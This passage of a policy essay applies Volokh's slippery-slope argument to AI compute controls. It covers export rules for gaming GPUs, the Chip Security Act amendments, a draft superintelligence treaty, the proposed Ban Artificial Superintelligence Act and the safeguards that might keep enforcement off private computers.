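The result depends on how many voters, like Taft, prefer strict enforcement to an ignored law but would rather have no law than either. In the example 20% do, and at least 15% must for strict enforcement to pass. If six of those 20 percentage points were voters who could live with an ignored ban, strict enforcement would get 54% and fail. Passing a mild ban first also loses some votes for a strict one. The 10% who like a mild ban best would have accepted a strict ban to avoid having none, but they oppose it once they have the mild one. Strict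 enforcement gains support only if voters like Taft outnumber this group.

Volokh says the percentages are invented. They prove that a mild ban can lead to a strict one that voters would have rejected at the start, but they don't show how often this happens.

### Volokh's four questions

For AI, the three choices could be no limit on open-weight models, a limit at hubs and hosts, and a limit on devices, such as a driver that blocks certain models. Volokh's warning is for people who want the limit at hubs and hosts but would hate the one on devices. He suggests they ask what enforcement problems the milder limit will cause and what stricter proposal those problems will make popular. He also suggests they ask whether that proposal is likely and harmful enough to justify opposing the milder limit, and whether anything can reduce the risk.

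After a ban at model hubs, people will keep the copies they already have, download new ones from foreign sites, and upload modified versions under other names. Stricter proposals could then include making possession an offence, adding limits to GPU drivers, or scanning stored files. Scanning would be harmful enough to matter to almost anyone who cares about privacy, so the main question is how likely it is.

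Violators of a ban on training runs above 10^26 FLOP would smuggle chips, rent them abroad or hide a data centre. Inspectors would find none of this by searching gaming PCs. The natural response is more inspectors, better sales records and stricter checks on cloud customers.

Volokh's example has only one stricter option, but real governments usually have several, and people who dislike ignored laws may be satisfied with the least intrusive one that works. American chip controls have expanded this way, with each new duty falling on companies. Enforcement is therefore most likely to spread to home computers when no measure aimed at companies would fix the problem.

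Volokh also lists reasons why support for enforcement may grow after a ban. If hubs and hosts dropped a model, most businesses would switch to a permitted one. Criminals would then make up a larger share of the remaining users, and voters would have less sympathy for those users. Politicians may also find it easier to ask for a little more enforcement than to admit that the ban was a mistake.

However, most violations would be invisible, because voters can't see a neighbour running a language model the way they can see drug dealers on a street corner. People who dislike ignored laws may not notice that this one is being ignored until somebody uses a banned model in a crime.

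### Export rules for gaming cards

Today's controls already cover some consumer GPUs. Since late 2023, American rules have required a licence to export chips to China if their total processing performance is 4,800 or more. Nvidia's RTX 4090, then its best gaming card, scored about 5,300. Because the card was not designed or marketed for data centres, an exception allowed exports if the seller notified the Bureau of Industry and Security beforehand and the bureau did not object. Nvidia instead stopped selling the card in China and released a slightly slower version, the RTX 4090 D. It later made a slower RTX 5090 for China too.

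So a rule aimed at AI data centres did spread to gaming hardware within about a year of the first controls. But it was enforced only at the border. Chinese gamers got a slower card, and nobody had to find out who they were or what they ran on it.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, examined whether this leniency left a large gap. Its paper *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, written while the bureau was seeking its 2025 budget, considered three ways Chinese buyers might stockpile gaming cards until 2035. In the baseline scenario, they import cards legally but keep purchases low enough that Washington doesn't tighten the rules. In the second, they invest massively while keeping broad access to the market, which IAPS thought implausible because the bureau would react. In the third, better enforcement restricts legal imports, and the buyers also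 turn to smuggling.

IAPS estimated that a well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands of cards, or even millions, over ten years. Better policy and enforcement would cut that number to about a third. A high-end gaming card cost less than a tenth as much as a data-centre chip and offered three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar. But IAPS expected data-centre chips to train large models about three times as fast in 2025 and five times as fast by 2035. At a tenth of the price, gaming cards would still do a little over three times as much training per dollar in 2025 and twice as much in 2035, not counting electricity, servers and the engineering to make the cards work together.

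The study concluded that such a stockpile could quickly reproduce GPT-4 but would not keep up with the frontier. Reproducing GPT-4 looks easy with newer cards. Outside estimates usually put its training compute at 2×10^25 FLOP. About 43,000 RTX 5090s could do that in 90 days if each performed 6×10^13 useful operations a second. The cards would cost a little over $100 million at 2025 prices.

Since then, Chinese developers have obtained compute from China's own chips, smuggling and foreign cloud services, the three sources that IAPS had predicted would determine interest in gaming cards. The stockpile would have been small anyway, at most about a fifth of the computing power IAPS expected from Chinese-made chips. But the American rule of November 2026 restricts foreign cloud services, and Congress may soon block more chip sales. Each restriction makes gaming cards a more attractive substitute,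 which gives officials a stronger reason to control them.

IAPS advised the bureau to keep the distinction between data-centre and consumer chips for now, because chip designers can easily work around a purely technical definition. It also advised the bureau to refuse the exception for any future gaming card well suited to large AI workloads, and eventually to replace the distinction with a technical one. This would make the exemption less secure. Gaming cards get faster with each generation, and a card that qualifies today because of how Nvidia sells it might fail a test based on speed.

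The study is mostly about training, so it is less relevant to what had become a larger worry by 2026, that a single gaming card can run a fairly capable trained model. Export controls can't do much about that, since hundreds of millions of graphics cards are already in use.

### The chip bills in Congress

Two amendments proposed for the annual defence bill in June 2026 kept the consumer exemption. One of them, Mast's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would require a licence to export advanced chips to China and several other countries. It covers any chip that scores at least 4,800 or reads at least 1,400 gigabytes a second from memory. The RTX 5090 exceeds both limits, at about 6,700 and 1,800, and is exempt only because the amendment excludes chips "not designed or marketed for use in a data center". Officials could later change the technical limits by publishing a notice,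 but removing that exclusion would take another act of Congress.

The other amendment contained a version of the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to verify that their chips have not been diverted to places such as China. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) lists audits, declarations by trusted companies and location checks based on signal delay as possible methods. Both its definition of covered products and its rules for interpretation exclude gaming cards. It also directs the Commerce Department to keep updating the definition so that it covers only data-centre products. It does not apply to chips inside the United States.

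These are good protections, though narrower than they may look. The amendment leaves intact the department's other export powers, which it used to restrict the RTX 4090. The clause on kill switches says only that the law does not direct the department to require them, which is weaker than forbidding them. The department could also keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. Under this text the record could not include a student's gaming PC, but a later law could extend a working system more easily than create a new one.

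Rehman, a blogger with no legal training who supports the bill and wants an international pause on AI, argues that the records should be mandatory because they could also help verify a treaty later. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) shows that the bill has become milder in other respects. The May 2025 version gave the department 180 days to require the first security mechanisms. By March 2026 the deadline was a year, and requiring improved mechanisms later had become optional. Rehman attributes the longer deadlines mainly to pressure from the chip industry.

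The industry's technical objection to chip tracking has weakened. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia staff had told him they could implement the tracking measures. The industry's trade association had called them "potentially infeasible" in March. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

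A House committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding the chip measures to the defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include three chip bills and that the text would probably appear within days. The measures were not yet law on 5 December, and the final wording could differ from the June amendments.

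### Small holdings under the draft treaty

Proposals to stop superintelligence make the consumer exemption harder to maintain. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would require monitoring of clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, as would a related agreement drafted at MIRI. Under the treaty, people could keep smaller holdings outside declared facilities if they did not combine them into a larger cluster, move them between sites to avoid monitoring, or use them for prohibited training. Governments would also make "reasonable efforts" to monitor the sale and accumulation of AI chips.

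A person with one or two gaming cards would be far below the limit. But the draft's definition of AI chips includes GPUs and may include other hardware that people can repurpose for AI. Another clause requires 14 days' notice before any transfer of AI chips, so that international officials can observe it. Read literally, this clause could apply to a shop selling a single graphics card. That is probably unintended, since the draft exempts small holdings and leaves the exact definition to an annex, but the annex would have to make the exception explicit.

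The limit would also be easy to lower. The head of the treaty's agency could change it immediately if waiting posed a security risk, and the change would last 30 days. To last longer, the change would need a majority of the members voting in a 15-member council. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough. The drafters note that 16 chips is already twice the number they call clearly safe in their book.

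Better training methods would give the council a reason to lower the limit. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year and the council lowered the limit to match, the limit would reach the speed of a single RTX 5090 in three to four years, or in a little over two at a sixfold rate. Even then, the card's small memory would keep it from training a large model, so the council might reasonably stop lowering the limit before that point. The draft also restricts research, including work on training methods suited to consumer hardware, and the exemption for home computers lasts only if those restrictions work.

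### A ban with no hardware floor

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, instead defines superintelligence by what a system can do. According to their summary, this includes a system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The summary mentions no amount of compute or type of hardware that would be exempt. A person who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

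The bill also covers systems that have not reached superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, reports that the bill lists six "precursor" traits and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. One trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the capacity to get around restrictions to hack into computers. The bill's sponsors said that today's models can automate such research and hack into computers in this way. The article concludes that the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current models, and adds that its criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

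Reason's criticism is sound about home computers, although Reason opposes the bill and a court or the new agency might read the traits more narrowly. If the law bans possession of any system with a certain ability, it covers a copy on a gaming PC as soon as a small model has that ability. Going by recent delays, that could happen about a year after a leading closed model gains the ability. People who downloaded the small model when it was legal would then have to delete it or risk prosecution.

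The bill would not by itself authorise police to scan private computers. Britain's offence of possessing models made to produce child abuse images doesn't either. But that offence covers only models made or adapted for a particular crime, while a ban on research ability could cover models that programmers use every day. Many people might ignore such a ban, and the government could not find most of them without looking at their computers. This closely matches the weakly enforced ban in Volokh's example.

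Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" limited to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design better ones. Such a bill could avoid much of the problem if it applied only to companies above a compute threshold, but not if it kept the ban on possession.

### When governments back down

The history of Prohibition supports both sides. National Prohibition began in January 1920, and the country repealed it in 1933. Enforcement escalated as Volokh describes when Congress raised the maximum sentence for selling alcohol to five years in prison in 1929, even for a first offence. But drinking at home remained legal throughout, and officers could get a warrant to search a private dwelling for liquor only if someone was using it for business, such as selling alcohol.

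The US government also backed down on encryption. It had restricted exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon and tried to keep a key to encrypted telephone calls, but it gave up on the keys and in 2000 removed most limits on exporting ordinary encryption products. Software companies wanted foreign customers, and good encryption was already available abroad, as is the case with open-weight models today.

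The government has backed down several times on AI policy itself. It withdrew its control on exporting model weights without ever enforcing it, lifted the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models within three weeks, and had not banned Kimi K3 by mid-October despite the alarm in July. None of these quite fits Volokh's example, because the government gave up before a lasting rule had failed in public. But they do show that powerful companies can get restrictions removed when those restrictions cost them money.

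Owners of gaming cards would have similar allies. Nvidia and the computer makers want to keep selling to them, and there are enough owners for members of Congress to worry about losing their votes. I expect these commercial and political interests would protect them better than any principle about privacy.

Enforcement has also sometimes tightened after a rule failed. Nvidia strengthened its mining limiter after the first version leaked, though a company can do this without a vote. Laws on child abuse images were extended from publishers to people who possess the images, and in Britain to people who possess models made to produce them. Few voters object, because the harm is terrible and the law affects few innocent people. If the public came to see certain AI models the same way, the exemption for private computers would be much less secure.

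### What an attack could change

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks public opinion will change this way after the first serious incident. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), he predicts that criminals will use open models for hacking and cause billions of dollars in damage, and that the government will then panic and ban open weights. He expects the same reaction if someone uses AI to kill even two people with anthrax. He thinks the public dislikes paying to prevent a disaster but is eager to react, and often to overreact, once one begins.

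Alexander stays neutral on open weights for now. They have many convinced supporters, so he thinks a campaign for an early ban would fail and use up political goodwill. He also expects a small attack to come before a catastrophic one, since AI should make terrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He admits that the main weakness in this argument is that biological attacks are rare and AI is improving fast, so a small attack may not come in time. He thinks hacking will probably provide a warning anyway.

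His forecast is plausible but far from certain. A government could respond to a wave of hacking by requiring companies to fix their software instead of banning models. It may also act before an attack, as the order against Anthropic shows, though that order applied to a closed model that the company could switch off.

An attack would weaken Volokh's argument against the mild rule, because voters might go straight to the strict one. In his example, 50% of voters initially prefer a strict ban to no ban. If an attack persuaded another 5%, the strict ban would pass without a mild one coming first. People who had blocked a rule for hubs in order to protect private computers would then have gained nothing. Volokh himself notes that refusing the first step can cause a backlash that leads to the second.

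A rule for hubs might prevent or delay such an attack, though it would do more against a wave of hacking than against a single terrorist. But if an attack happened anyway, the government would already have used the measures aimed at companies, and most of the remaining proposals would concern private machines.

### Which safeguards would hold

Sastry and colleagues propose the most direct safeguard, which is to exclude consumer-scale compute and non-AI chips from many compute controls. They argue that many worries about privacy and concentrated power are most serious if governments apply those controls to computing at every scale. They also recommend limiting the controls to risks that justify acting before harm occurs, and periodically reviewing which technologies need control.

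The exclusion works well for frontier training because an official looking for 32,000 H100s loses no useful information by ignoring gaming PCs. But it would undermine a ban meant to stop every copy of a small model, because it exempts the computers the ban most needs to cover. A legislature could pass both the ban and the exclusion, but the ban could not achieve its purpose, and its supporters would soon ask to remove the exclusion.

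The way a law defines the exclusion also matters when thresholds have to fall. If it exempts clusters below 16 H100-equivalents, every reduction in that number brings more private owners under the rule. An exemption for consumer chips, like the one in the June amendments, stays the same as the training threshold falls, but it leaves a growing gap because people can build clusters from exempt cards. Reporting bulk sales would narrow the gap, but only while training a dangerous model took more than one or two cards. After that, no exclusion could exempt home computers and still serve the purpose of the limit.

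Volokh suggests that supporters of a mild rule could offer assurances in advance that they will reject the strict one. A constitutional limit is stronger than a politician's promise or a statute, which a later Congress can repeal. Volokh's article discusses using constitutional rights this way: if courts would strike down a scan of every computer, people can support a rule for hubs with less fear that it will lead to one. The Fourth Amendment would probably be a serious obstacle to searching everyone's files without suspicion, but it would offer much less protection against a driver that blocks certain programs and reports nothing.

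An expiry date could also help, depending on what expires. In Volokh's example, a mild ban that expired would pass again with 60%. If strict enforcement and the ban expired together, voters would have to choose between renewing both and having no ban, and only 50% would vote to renew. The same voters could then pass another mild ban, but they would have to repeat the whole process to get back to strict enforcement.

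### Where the argument is strong and where it is weak

The slippery-slope argument is weak against a rule that covers only training above a fixed, high threshold. If such a rule fails, officials can inspect more companies, but searching homes would not help. The argument is also weak against limits on government purchasing and against rules for hubs that aim only to reduce ordinary commercial use. Supporters of those rules can tolerate private copies, so they need not see evasion as failure.

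The argument that enforcement would spread to consumer GPUs is stronger for a training limit that has to fall as methods improve. For the first few years, a falling limit would extend enforcement only to universities and smaller companies, which is a real loss of privacy but still far from a search of gaming PCs. After that, how far enforcement spreads depends on how much algorithms improve. A country that wanted a pause of two or three years could write an exemption for consumer GPUs into law and probably keep it, while one that wanted to prevent AI from having a given ability for decades would face growing pressure to remove the exemption.

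The argument is strongest against a ban on possessing any model with a certain ability, and against a hub ban whose stated purpose is to keep a weapon from every attacker. Either ban fails if a single private copy remains, and stricter rules for companies cannot remove that copy. Someone who supports either ban but opposes searches of private computers should say beforehand how many remaining copies they would accept. If they would accept none, Volokh's warning applies in full.
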